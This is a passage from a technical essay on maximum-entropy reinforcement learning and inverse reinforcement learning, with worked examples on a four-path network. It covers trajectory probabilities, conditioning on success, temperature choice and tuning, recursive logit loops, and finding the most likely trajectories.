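$$\alpha\log p(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \;-\; V(s_0) \;-\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}V(s_t)$$

The rewards in this expression are undiscounted, even though the policy is soft-optimal for discounted ones. The effect of discounting appears in the last term, which depends on the states along the path. A path that postpones its penalties passes through states with low values, and because of the minus sign, these low values raise the path's probability, as they should for an agent that gives less weight to later penalties.

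In the four-path example, the effect is tiny because A and B have similar values. At γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the path through A has probability 0.478 and each path through B has probability 0.174, a ratio of 2.75. Using undiscounted returns would give a ratio of 2.72, and using discounted returns would give 2.46.

Longer trajectories show a bigger discrepancy. Suppose two trajectories share their first 20 steps, then separate for one final step, on which one earns 1 more than the other. Their returns from the point of separation differ by 1, so at α = 1 the agent makes the better trajectory e times (about 2.7 times) as likely. Measured from the start, however, their discounted returns differ by only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, and exponentiating them would give a ratio of 1.13. The undiscounted return gives the right ratio here, but the discounted return gives it when the trajectories separate at the start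 and differ only in that one receives its negative rewards later. So no single definition of return gives the trajectory probabilities in general.

This is easy to miss because published versions of the formula often contain a discount factor. Gleave and Toyer prove that what they call the discounted likelihood is proportional to the exponential of the discounted return. They compute this likelihood by raising the probability of the action at step t to the power γ^t, which makes the values cancel again. They point out that for γ below 1 the result isn't a normalised probability distribution. For the four paths at γ = 0.9, the discounted likelihoods add to 1.06, so they aren't the probabilities of the paths, though they are useful for fitting rewards.

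### Chance and luck

When actions have random results, the policy uses the expected value of the next state, while the trajectory contains the state that actually came up. Define the luck of a step as the difference between them:

$$\ell_t = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

Since Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + E[V(s′)], the log probability of an action becomes

$$\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) - \ell_t$$

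The values cancel as before, but the luck stays. Adding the log probabilities of the start and of the transitions gives, without discounting,

$$\log p(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[R(\tau) - V(s_0) - \sum_t \ell_t\Big]$$

The agent chooses an action before it knows the outcome, so a lucky outcome can't have made that action more likely. Subtracting the luck removes the part of the return that came from the outcome being lucky. As a result, a trajectory with a high return can be much less likely than one with a low return, even if both follow from the same action.

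The discounting term is a special case of luck, because discounting is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at each step. If the agent survives a step and reaches s′, its luck is V(s′) − γV(s′) = (1 − γ)V(s′), which is the discounting term.

Luck averages to zero over many repetitions of the same action. Gleave and Toyer use this to compute the average log-likelihood of demonstrations, which then depends on the rewards only through the expected return and V(s₀). They warn that this step is exact only if the demonstrations match the true transition probabilities, which a finite sample may not do, but they consider it a reasonable approximation for large datasets. The approximation isn't justified for a single observed trajectory, so its log-likelihood has to include the luck.

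### Conditioning on success

The over-optimistic soft values mentioned earlier, which arise when the dynamics are random, come from this distribution over trajectories:

$$p(\tau\mid\text{success}) \propto p(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\exp(R(\tau)/\alpha)$$

Levine traces this to control as inference, an approach that adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step to record whether the step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is exp(r/α). (This requires rewards of zero or less, which can be ensured by subtracting the largest reward from all of them.) Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over what the agent did, assuming every step was optimal. This is the soft-optimal distribution when the dynamics are deterministic, but a different one when they are random.

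Suppose an agent chooses between a sure return of 0 and a gamble that returns +2 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The gamble's expected return is −8.8, so at α = 1 the soft-optimal policy from the previous derivation takes it with probability e^−8.8/(1 + e^−8.8), about 0.015%. Conditioning on success instead gives the gamble a weight of 0.1e² + 0.9e^−10 = 0.739 against 1 for the safe option, which makes its probability 42%.

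| Trajectory | Return | Conditioning on success | Causal-entropy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0 | 57.5% | 99.985% |
| Gamble, win | +2 | 42.5% | 0.0015% |
| Gamble, lose | −10 | 0.002% | 0.0136% |

Subtracting 2 from every return helps show why the answers differ so much, because the exponentials can then serve as probabilities of success. A winning gamble now always succeeds, the safe option succeeds 13.5% of the time, and a losing gamble almost never does. If 1,000 agents play safe and 1,000 gamble, about 135 of the safe agents and about 100 of the gamblers succeed. Gamblers therefore make up 42% of the 235 successes, which by Bayes' rule is the correct probability that an agent gambled, given that it succeeded. The 900 gamblers who lost 10 don't affect this figure because they aren't among the successes, but anyone predicting what an agent will do, or advising it, has to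 count them.

Conditioning also changes the dynamics. Among successful gamblers, 99.994% won a bet that has only a 10% chance of winning. In Levine's account, the agent incurs a penalty for changing the odds in this way. The penalty for raising the chance of winning from 10% to nearly 100% is about log 10 = 2.30. The gamble is therefore worth 2 − 2.30 = −0.30 to this agent, only slightly less than the safe option.

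No real agent can do this. Gleave and Toyer note that if a transition has probability ε, no policy can give a trajectory containing it a probability above ε, however high the trajectory's return. The winning gamble can therefore have a probability of at most 10%, yet conditioning gives it 42.5%. An agent that gambled 42% of the time would have an expected return of −3.7, whereas the conditioned distribution has an average return of +0.85.

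Gleave and Toyer illustrate the same failure with a small problem called RiskyPath, simplified from an example in Ziebart's thesis. The agent can take a sure route that reaches a state with a reward of 1 in two steps, or a shortcut that leads there directly half the time and otherwise to a state with a reward of −100. The shortcut is much worse than the sure route at any discount factor. But at α = 1 the conditioned model applies a penalty of only log 2, or about 0.69, to the good outcome, and a small enough discount factor makes arriving one step earlier worth more than that. If the agent collects its reward once, on arrival, the model takes the shortcut more often than the sure route whenever γ is below about 0.31. Even without discounting, it takes the shortcut a third of the time.

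Levine's correction, which holds the dynamics fixed, amounts to approximating the conditioned distribution with one of the form

$$q(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

He chooses the policy that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the conditioned distribution, which is the target. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, which leaves

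$$\log p(\text{success}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t \frac{r_t}{\alpha} - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

up to an additive constant. This is a standard bound from variational inference, a family of methods that replace a difficult distribution with the nearest one of a simpler form. Multiplied by α, its right-hand side is the maximum-entropy objective, so the best policy is the soft-optimal one. In the gamble, the logarithm of the total weight of the target is 0.553 and the best achievable right-hand side is 0.00015. The gap between them is the remaining divergence. No policy can close it, because closing it would take control over the bet.

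Ziebart and colleagues (2008) reached the conditioned model for random dynamics by a heuristic argument. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it a better foundation. They prove that, among all distributions over trajectories that match the average features of the observed behaviour, it is the closest to the distribution that the dynamics alone would produce. The proof is sound, but the minimisation doesn't hold the transition probabilities fixed, so it ranges over distributions that no policy could generate. In the gamble, the agent still wins almost every time under this closest distribution.

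Levine assumes for simplicity that, before we condition on success, the agent picks uniformly among its actions. This makes no difference when every state has the same number of actions, but otherwise conditioning on success can give a distribution that isn't soft-optimal, even with deterministic dynamics. In the four-path example, A has one action and B has three, so a traveller picking at random would take the path through A half the time and each path through B a sixth of the time. Conditioning this traveller on success at α = 1 gives the path through A a probability of 0.731, instead of the soft-optimal 0.475. Levine's formula for the trajectory distribution leaves out the action probabilities, so it gives the soft-optimal result.

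### Why the exponential form is a postulate

The trajectory distribution has the same form as the distribution over states of a physical system at thermal equilibrium, where the probability of a state is proportional to the exponential of minus its energy divided by temperature. Minus the return takes the place of energy. This similarity might suggest that agents follow the distribution for the same reason gases do.

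The review *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) traces maximum-entropy reinforcement learning to an inference problem over whole paths. Its main tool is Sanov's theorem, a result about unlikely averages in large samples. Suppose 1,000 travellers each pick one of the four paths uniformly at random, and their average return happens to be −4.525. Exactly 475 must have gone through A. The other 525 could have used the three corridors in any proportions, but the most likely split is an even one, with 175 in each. The resulting proportions across all four paths are the soft-optimal ones at α = 1. In general, the theorem picks out the distribution closest to the original one, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those with the observed average.

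Applying this to real travellers requires assuming that the average return is all anyone knows about their trips, and choosing the distribution they would have followed otherwise. Suppose the original travellers tossed a coin at S and then picked a corridor at random, so that half of them went through A. To lower that share to 47.5%, the exponential would need a slightly negative weight on return, as if travellers mildly preferred the lower-return route. An analyst can therefore infer opposite preferences from the same trips, depending on what they take as undirected behaviour.

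The physical analogy is also weaker than it looks. A gas exchanges energy with its surroundings, which set a temperature that a thermometer can measure. For a traveller, the modeller picks α or fits it to data. Blumenthal and colleagues themselves describe the connection between maximum-entropy inference and equilibrium thermodynamics as heuristic. Maximum entropy is therefore a postulate about behaviour, and a reasonable one when little is known. Testing whether it holds for a particular group of drivers requires comparing its predictions with the routes they take.

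### Which states the agent passes through

The probability that a trajectory passes through a given state is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that contain it. Computing this sum directly is feasible for four paths, but a city's road network has too many. The forward–backward recursion computes the same probability in two sweeps, one in each direction.

For each state, let f(s) be the total weight of all the ways of getting there from the start, and let b(s) be the total weight of all the ways of getting from there to the goal. With deterministic dynamics, no discounting and no loops,

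$$f(s') = \sum_{(s,a)\,\to\, s'} f(s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad b(s) = \sum_a e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}\,b(s')$$

with f(s₀) = 1 and b(goal) = 1. The first sum covers every state and action that lead to s′. The backward weight needs no new work, because b(s) = exp(V(s)/α). Every way in can combine with every way out, so the total weight of the trajectories through s is f(s)b(s), and

$$P(\text{pass through } s) = \frac{f(s)\,b(s)}{Z}$$

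For the four paths at α = 1:

| State | Forward weight f | Backward weight b | Probability of passing through |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.0385 | 1 |
| A | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.525 |
| Goal | 0.0385 | 1 | 1 |

The probability of using a particular road from s to s′ is f(s) exp(r/α) b(s′)/Z, which gives 0.175 for each corridor from B.

If the network has loops, a path can reach the same state at several steps, so the recursion has to keep separate totals for each step. For trajectories of varying length, Snoswell and colleagues give a basic algorithm that runs a separate backward sweep for each possible length, so its running time grows with the square of the longest length. To avoid this, they pad the shorter trajectories to the same length with an artificial state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave. One backward sweep is then enough, and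 the running time grows in proportion to the longest length.

Inferring rewards from behaviour depends heavily on visit probabilities, because the usual method adjusts the rewards until the expected visits match the observed ones. Snoswell and colleagues found, and the original authors confirmed, that the published algorithms for the 2008 model compute these probabilities only approximately. In experiments, Snoswell and colleagues' exact algorithm recovered rewards better and was fast enough for a large set of real driving data.

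With random dynamics, their recursion multiplies the weights by the transition probabilities, so it computes visits for the conditioned model and would report that 42% of agents take the gamble. For the soft-optimal policy, run the policy forward instead. Begin with the starting distribution d₀ and repeat

$$d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} d_t(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here d_t(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. This also works with discounted policies, since it uses only their action probabilities.

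Summing d_t(s) over all steps gives the expected number of visits to s, which can differ from the probability of ever visiting s. If half of all trips never reach a roundabout and the other half pass it twice, the expected number of visits is 1, but the probability of passing it at all is 0.5. One can get that probability by making the roundabout an end point and calculating how often the agent arrives there.

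### Where the trajectory ends

In some problems, an agent can reach many possible endings, and we want to know how likely each one is. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024), a thesis on building complex objects step by step, introduces this with the Galton board, in which beads bounce left or right off rows of pins and collect in bins at the bottom. With four rows and equal chances of going left or right, each of the 16 paths has probability 1/16. Six paths lead to the middle bin and one leads to each outermost bin, so a bead is six times as likely to land in the middle bin as in either outermost bin.

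Under a soft-optimal policy, the probability of an ending is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that lead to it. Deleu considers problems in which the return depends only on the final object, such as a molecule assembled from fragments. The trajectory formula gives equal probability to every sequence of steps that produces the same molecule. A molecule that the agent can assemble in six ways is therefore six times as likely as an equally good one that it can assemble in only one way. If an agent often reaches an ending, an analyst can't conclude that the agent values it more, because there may be more ways to reach it.

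Deleu also distinguishes ending in a state from passing through it. In some problems the agent may either stop at a state or continue, and a trajectory that continues doesn't count towards the probability of ending there.

### Guessing the goal from part of a route

An observer who has seen only the beginning of a trip may want to know where the traveller is going. Let V_g be the soft values when the goal is g. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the cancellation works just as well for a partial trajectory, except that the value of its last state s_k remains:

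$$p(\text{partial trajectory}\mid g) = \exp\Big(\frac{R + V_g(s_k) - V_g(s_0)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each goal. If the costs so far are the same whatever the destination, R cancels too, leaving

$$P(g\mid\text{partial trajectory}) \propto P(g)\,\exp\Big(\frac{V_g(s_k) - V_g(s_0)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

So the route is evidence for the goals it has brought closer, as measured by the rise in soft value. This evidence depends only on where the route started and where it is now.

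Suppose the four-path network also has a shop, with a road from A at a cost of 4 and a road from B at a cost of 1. Before the trip, the original goal and the shop are equally likely destinations. The traveller then goes from S to B. At α = 1, someone heading for the original goal makes this move with probability 0.525 and someone heading for the shop with probability 0.953, so the probability that the traveller is heading for the shop rises from 50% to 64%. If the traveller had gone to A instead, it would have fallen to 9%.

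The shortcut through soft values fails when the dynamics are random or the policy discounts future rewards, but multiplying the action probabilities along the route still gives the right likelihood for each goal. The transition probabilities don't depend on the goal, so they cancel when goals are compared. They wouldn't cancel in the conditioned model. Under that model, a gust of wind that blew a sailing boat towards one harbour would be evidence that the sailor wanted to go there.

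These guesses also depend heavily on the temperature. At α = 0.25, the trip to B makes it 95% likely that the traveller is heading for the shop, because a traveller heading for the original goal would almost always have gone to A. At α = 10, the same trip lowers the probability of the shop to 44%, because costs hardly affect the traveller's choices and B has three corridors to the original goal but only one road to the shop.

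## Choosing the temperature

The probability of every trajectory depends on the temperature α, so anyone who uses these probabilities to explain behaviour has to choose a value and defend it. The four-path example shows how much depends on the choice:

| Temperature α | Probability of the path through A | Probability of each path through B | Expected return | Path entropy (nats) | Effective number of trajectories |
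|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.948 | 0.017 | −4.05 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.096 | −4.29 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.175 | −4.52 | 1.27 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 0.215 | −4.65 | 1.36 | 3.9 |
| → ∞ | 0.25 | 0.25 | −4.75 | 1.39 | 4 |

Path entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole trajectories. It equals the causal entropy when the dynamics are deterministic. Its exponential is the effective number of trajectories, which is the number of equally likely trajectories that would have the same entropy. At α = 1 this number is already 3.6 out of a possible 4, although the path through A is still 2.7 times as likely as any other.

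### How return and entropy respond

For deterministic, undiscounted problems, the effect of a small change in temperature depends only on α and the variance of the return. Let w = 1/α, so that Z = Σ exp(wR). Differentiating log Z once with respect to w gives the expected return, and differentiating it again gives the variance:

$$\frac{d\log Z}{dw} = \mathbb{E}[R], \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{dw} = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

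The log probability of a trajectory is wR − log Z, so the path entropy is H = log Z − wE[R], and its derivative with respect to w is −w Var(R). Since dw/dα = −1/α²,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{d\alpha} = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\alpha^2}, \qquad \frac{dH}{d\alpha} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\alpha^3}$$

Raising the temperature therefore lowers the expected return and raises the entropy, unless all trajectories have the same return. The derivative of the expected return divided by that of the entropy is −α, so a small increase in entropy lowers the expected return by α per nat.

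Raising the temperature α lowers the expected return substantially only over a limited range of temperatures. In the example, raising α by 0.01 lowers the expected return by about 0.008 at α = 0.5, but by only 0.0002 at α = 0.1 and 0.00002 at α = 10. The effect is small at low temperatures because almost every trip has the same return, so the variance is tiny. At high temperatures it is small because the variance is divided by α², which is large.

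With random dynamics, the variance formulas fail because the policy can't control the part of the variance that comes from chance. But raising the temperature still never raises the expected return or lowers the causal entropy, and the expected return still falls at a rate of α per extra nat of entropy.

As α approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the trajectories with the highest return. If several tie, each gets the same share. For example, if the corridor from A had a reward of −3 instead of −2, all four paths would have a return of −5 and a probability of one quarter at every temperature, so three quarters of travellers would go to B. Any split among these paths satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation, but the low-temperature limit is the hard-optimal policy with the most entropy.

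As α approaches infinity, all trajectories become equally likely, which is different from choosing each action at random. For example, most possible routes through a city are long and winding, so most travellers would take detours at a very high temperature.

Whether a temperature is too high depends on the number of alternative paths. If N other paths are each worse than the best one by Δ, the best path keeps at least half the probability only if α ≤ Δ/ln N. With Δ = 1, this limit is 0.91 for three alternatives and 0.07 for a million. A temperature that suits a small example can therefore be far too high for a real road network.

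### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards

Only the ratio R/α enters the trajectory formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α. In the four-path example, the path through A has probability 0.475 at α = 1. Either doubling all the costs or halving α to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.711. An observer who sees 71.1% of travellers go through A can't tell whether they care twice as much about costs or choose at half the temperature.

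Economists have the same problem with discrete-choice models such as the recursive logit, in which Gumbel noise represents what the analyst can't see. Noise of scale α gives the soft-optimal probabilities at temperature α. Its standard deviation on each option is about 1.28α, so the temperature measures how much the analyst is missing. The econirl software's documentation page *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence* treats this scale as a convention unless outside information fixes it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows this convention, setting the temperature to 1 and interpreting all rewards in those units.

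Measuring rewards in known units solves the problem. If the reward is minus the travel time in minutes, then α is also in minutes, and the analyst can estimate it from the data. If the analyst instead fits separate weights for time and tolls with α fixed at 1, only their ratio, the toll a driver would pay to save a minute, has a clear meaning. If both weights are twice as large for experienced drivers as for novices, experienced drivers may care more about time and money, or they may choose more consistently, and the analyst can't tell which from their routes.

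Even with α fixed, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. van der Laan and colleagues show that one of them is always the logarithm of the policy. In the four-path example at α = 1, this reward is −0.74 for moving to A, 0 for the corridor from A, −0.65 for moving to B and −1.10 for each corridor from B. The path through A still has a return 1 higher than the others, so all the probabilities stay the same, but the corridor whose true reward is −2 now has a reward of 0. An observer can therefore infer from choices how much better one route was than another, in units of the temperature, but not which step of the route had a low reward.

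### Loops and infinite values

In networks with loops, too high a temperature can make the soft values infinite, as in the earlier example with two loops. To find the limit more generally, take a state with a free exit and b different loops back to itself, each costing c. There are bᵏ ways to make k laps, each with weight exp(−kc/α), so

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} q^k, \qquad q = b\,e^{-c/\alpha}$$

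This sum is finite only if q is less than 1, which means α < c/ln b. For two loops with a cost of 1, the limit on α is 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, as before. With a single loop there is no limit, because q is below 1 at every temperature.

The predictions become implausible well before Z becomes infinite. The average number of laps is q/(1 − q), which is 0.4 at α = 0.5, 2.8 at α = 1 and 47 at α = 1.4. A real driver who could leave for free wouldn't circle nearly three times on average. Zimmermann and Frejinger give a milder example, a small network with one loop of length 3.5. At a temperature of 1, paths without a loop have about 97% of the probability, and paths with two or more laps have only 0.09%.

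For a general network, let M be the matrix whose entry for two states is the total weight, exp(r/α), of the actions leading from the first to the second. The quantities z(s) = exp(V(s)/α) then satisfy a linear system:

$$z = Mz + e_{\text{goal}}, \qquad z = (I-M)^{-1}e_{\text{goal}}$$

where e_goal is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, gives the condition for a valid solution: the spectral radius of M, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, must be below 1. Making every reward negative doesn't guarantee this, as the two loops show.

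In *Undiscounted recursive path choice models*, Mai and Frejinger (2022) studied when repeated Bellman updates converge, which nobody had established for these models. They prove that, under certain conditions on the parameters, each update brings any two sets of values closer together, so the updates converge to a single solution. As Oyama states the result, the updates converge if every row of M sums to less than 1. This test is easy to apply but stricter than necessary. The four-path network fails it at B once α reaches about 2.73, yet its values are finite at every temperature because it has no loops.

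The breakdown looks different depending on how the values are computed. At α = 2, the two-loop example has q = 1.21, and solving the linear system gives z = 1/(1 − q) = −4.7. But z is a sum of positive weights, so it can't be negative, and V can't be computed from its logarithm. Value iteration doesn't converge at this temperature, and V eventually rises by 0.39 per sweep, which is the entropy bonus for a lap minus its cost. At α = 1.45, the eventual rise is only 0.005 per sweep, so a program that stops when values change by less than 0.01 would report a finite value when the true one is infinite.

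This causes trouble when analysts fit a model, because the search may try parameters that have no valid solution even if the true ones do. Oyama simulated trips on a standard test network, with drivers who disliked long roads but liked roads with high capacity. The ordinary method converged to the right answer from one set of initial values, but from another it failed on all ten samples because the search moved into the region without a solution.

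Oyama limits the number of steps in a path, which makes Z finite at any temperature. With this limit, the model recovered the true parameters in all ten samples. Fitting it to data on pedestrians in Yokohama also showed a preference for streets with greenery, whereas fitting the ordinary model had failed from every starting point tried. But even with the limit, paths with many loops remain likely at high temperatures. In the two-loop example, a traveller allowed at most 20 laps at α = 2 would still make about 16 on average. The limit also makes the probabilities at a junction depend on how many steps remain.

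Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, avoid repeated value iteration by fitting the parameters and values together in one convex optimisation problem. This makes the search more stable but can't help if no valid solution exists. In one of their examples, a network has two loops whose total rewards are negatives of each other, whatever the parameters. The two loops' weights always add up to at least 2, so no choice of parameters gives a valid solution.

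Discounting also keeps the values finite, but trajectory probabilities then no longer depend only on the return. If only α is unknown and all rewards are negative, starting at a low temperature and searching upwards is easier, because the values are finite at every temperature below the critical one.

### Fitting the temperature to behaviour

To explain how someone behaves, the natural choice is the temperature that makes their observed trips most likely. With known rewards, a deterministic network, no discounting and n trips from the same start to the same goal, the log-likelihood is

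$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R_i}{\alpha} - n\log Z$$

Differentiating with respect to 1/α shows that the model's expected return equals the average return of the observed trips at the maximum. Because the expected return always falls as α rises, at most one temperature can make the two equal.

Suppose 80 of 100 travellers go through A, so the average return is −4.2. To match this, α must satisfy 1/(1 + 3e^(−1/α)) = 0.8, which gives α of about 0.40. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.25 for 1/α, so the 95% confidence interval for α is about 0.34 to 0.50. Over that interval, the probability of the path through A ranges from about 0.71 to 0.87. An explanation should report this uncertainty.

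If all 100 travellers went through A, the best fit would be α = 0. If more than 75 went through B, no positive temperature would match the average, because even travellers choosing completely at random go through B only 75% of the time. The fitted temperature would then grow without bound, probably because the assumed costs are wrong. Matching the average doesn't show that the costs are right. If all 20 travellers who went through B took the first corridor, the fitted temperature would still be 0.40, although the model predicts an even split among the corridors.

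The fit also has to account for all possible paths, not just a list of plausible ones. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travellers on a network of 15 paths with a travel-time weight of −2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5 in units of time. A model that compared each observed path with a list of only five gave a weight of +3.35, as if travellers preferred slow routes. The recursive model, which covers all 15 paths without listing them, gave −2.15 (standard error 0.15), or a temperature of about 0.47. Its estimate was still close, at −2.04, when the simulated travellers never considered the three worst paths.

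If trips have different starts or destinations, each trip's log-likelihood needs its own Z. If the dynamics are random or rewards are discounted, the analyst can instead maximise the sum of the log probabilities of the observed actions.

### Tuning the temperature during training

In training, there is often no behaviour to fit, and the temperature is a tool for getting good results. A fixed value is awkward because the right one depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) therefore lets the user choose a minimum average entropy and treats α as the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. The algorithm adjusts α by minimising

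$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\alpha\,(\log \pi(a\mid s) + H_{\text{target}})\big]$$

which raises α when the entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. If someone doubles all the rewards, α doubles too, and the policy stays the same.

The usual rule of thumb is to set the target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions. If each action ranges from −1 to 1, this corresponds roughly to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.09 in each dimension. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a more conservative target or a separate safety layer where safety is critical.

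The constraint sets a minimum entropy, but the algorithm lowers α whenever the entropy exceeds the target, so in practice it holds the entropy at that minimum. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) modifies the method to allow more entropy. In simulations, this made policies more robust to disturbances, but they sometimes performed worse without disturbances. If a target is impossible to reach, the temperature grows without limit, as *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) warns. In the four-path example, this would happen with any path-entropy target above ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

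Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, make two criticisms of this method. One is that the soft Q-values include α, so every adjustment of the temperature changes the values that the critic is trying to learn. The other is that the method controls the entropy of single steps and ignores how much builds up over a trajectory. Their algorithm, DSAC-E, therefore learns one critic for future rewards and another for future entropy, neither of which involves α. The policy maximises the reward value plus α times the total entropy, and the algorithm adjusts α until the discounted entropy of the trajectory matches a budget:

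$$H_{\text{budget}} = \frac{\rho\,H_0}{1-\gamma}$$

Here H₀ is the usual single-step target and ρ is a scaling factor. Since H₀ is negative, a larger ρ means less randomness.

Zhan and colleagues tested DSAC-E on eight simulated control tasks with five random seeds each. It had the highest average return on seven and tied for the highest on the eighth. On Humanoid, a simulated human body that has to run without falling, it averaged 12,542, compared with 10,829 for DSAC-T (the algorithm it extends) and 9,336 for soft actor-critic. It beat DSAC-T by about 22% on Ant and 21% on Walker2d, two other walking robots. On Hopper the gain was 7%, which is less than one standard deviation.

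The comparison on Humanoid favours the new method, because DSAC-E used ρ = 20 there while DSAC-T kept the equivalent of ρ = 1. Further tests separate the effects:

| Version, on Humanoid | Average return |
|---|---|
| DSAC-T | 10,829 ± 243 |
| DSAC-T with ρ = 20 | 11,455 ± 404 |
| With separate critics as well | 11,786 ± 374 |
| With the trajectory budget as well (DSAC-E) | 12,542 ± 280 |

When both methods use ρ = 20, DSAC-E's advantage falls from 16% to 9%, so the lower entropy target alone accounts for more than a third of the improvement.

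The entropy budget is also very low. Humanoid has 17 action dimensions, so ρ = 20 means an average of −340 nats per step, or −20 per dimension. An ordinary Gaussian would need a standard deviation of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to reach that. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reducing the entropy bonus to nearly zero.

*Mind Your Entropy* shows theoretically that a smaller entropy budget raises an upper limit on the return, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher return. With exact values, both tuning rules only select a number α, so they choose from the same family of soft-optimal policies. Any advantage of DSAC-E must therefore come from selecting a better α or from learning more reliably, and the gain from separate critics is modest evidence for the second.

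Another approach is to lower the temperature on a schedule. Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, argue that the temperature should fall slowly while rewards vary a lot, because the policy must then adapt more. Their schedule did better than automatic tuning on a version of Humanoid. Automatic tuning first lowered α so quickly that the policy became almost deterministic, and then had to raise it again.

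All these training methods fix or adjust the amount of randomness to help the agent learn, so they are unsuitable for explaining observed behaviour. Suppose 95% of one group of drivers take the path through A, but only 71% of another group do. Maximum likelihood gives temperatures of about 0.25 and 0.5, while an entropy target of 0.92 nats would give 0.5 for both and hide the difference. If a trained agent's policy is available, the analyst doesn't need to fit a temperature and can use the action probabilities the agent runs with.

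## Finding the most likely trajectory

Someone explaining behaviour may want to show a single trajectory instead of a distribution over all of them, and the natural choice is the most likely one. Standard shortest-path algorithms can find it. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the most likely trajectory is always the one with the highest return, so an ordinary planner would also find it.

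### The search

The probability of a trajectory is a product, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. Let W(s) be the log probability of the most likely way to finish the episode from state s. Then

$$W(s)=\max_{a,\,s'}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)+\log P(s'\mid s,a)+W(s')\big],\qquad W(\text{goal})=0$$

This is the Viterbi recursion, which resembles the ordinary Bellman equation with log probabilities in place of rewards. A program works backwards from the goal and stores, for each state, the action and next state that gave the maximum. Following these stored steps from the start gives the most likely trajectory. Adding log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities avoids numerical underflow.

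In the four-path example at α = 1, the agent has no choice at A, so W(A) = 0. At B each corridor has probability one third, so W(B) = −1.099. From S, going to A gives −0.744 + 0 = −0.744, and going to B gives −0.645 − 1.099 = −1.744. The path through A is therefore the most likely, with probability exp(−0.744) = 0.475.

One backward sweep is enough if the network has no loops. If it has loops, we can treat −log π − log P as the length of each transition and find the shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm. The algorithm requires lengths that are never negative, and these never are because no probability exceeds one. For the same reason, going round a loop never makes a trajectory more likely. With n states and m possible transitions, Dijkstra's algorithm takes time proportional to m + n log n. If trajectories may have at most h steps, the Viterbi recursion needs a separate W for each number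 of steps remaining and takes time proportional to hm.

This computation is manageable for a city's road network. Snoswell and colleagues compared predicted most likely paths with 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. Evaluating a model took about 60 hours on a 24-core machine, or roughly 11 seconds per trip.

### The k best trajectories

Storing the k most likely ways to finish from each state, instead of only the most likely one, gives the k most likely trajectories. A state's list comes from taking the lists of the states that can follow it, adding the log probability of the step to each entry, merging the lists, and keeping the k best entries.

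Researchers in model checking, which tests whether a formal model of a system meets its specification, use the same idea to show how a system can fail. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) shows that finding the most probable path to a failure in a Markov chain is a shortest-path problem, and that k-shortest-paths algorithms find the next most probable paths. A Markov chain has fixed transition probabilities and no actions to choose. A Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain once we fix the policy, so the method also applies to soft-optimal policies.

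*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022) gives a running time proportional to hm + hk log(m/n) for finding k paths of at most h steps in a model with n states and m transitions. The first term is the time needed to find a single path, so extra paths add little time. With 10,000 states, 30,000 transitions and a limit of 100 steps, finding 1,000 paths instead of one adds about 4% to the running time, if the two terms have similar constants.

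In the four-path example, the three paths through B tie for second place, so a program that lists the two best paths chooses one of the three arbitrarily and should report the tie. In a network with loops, the list may fill up with versions of one route that differ only in how many times they go around a loop. Excluding them requires an algorithm that forbids repeated states.

### Why the most likely trajectory has the highest return

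For deterministic, undiscounted problems, the trajectory formula gives

$$\log p(\tau)=\frac{R(\tau)-V(s_0)}{\alpha}$$

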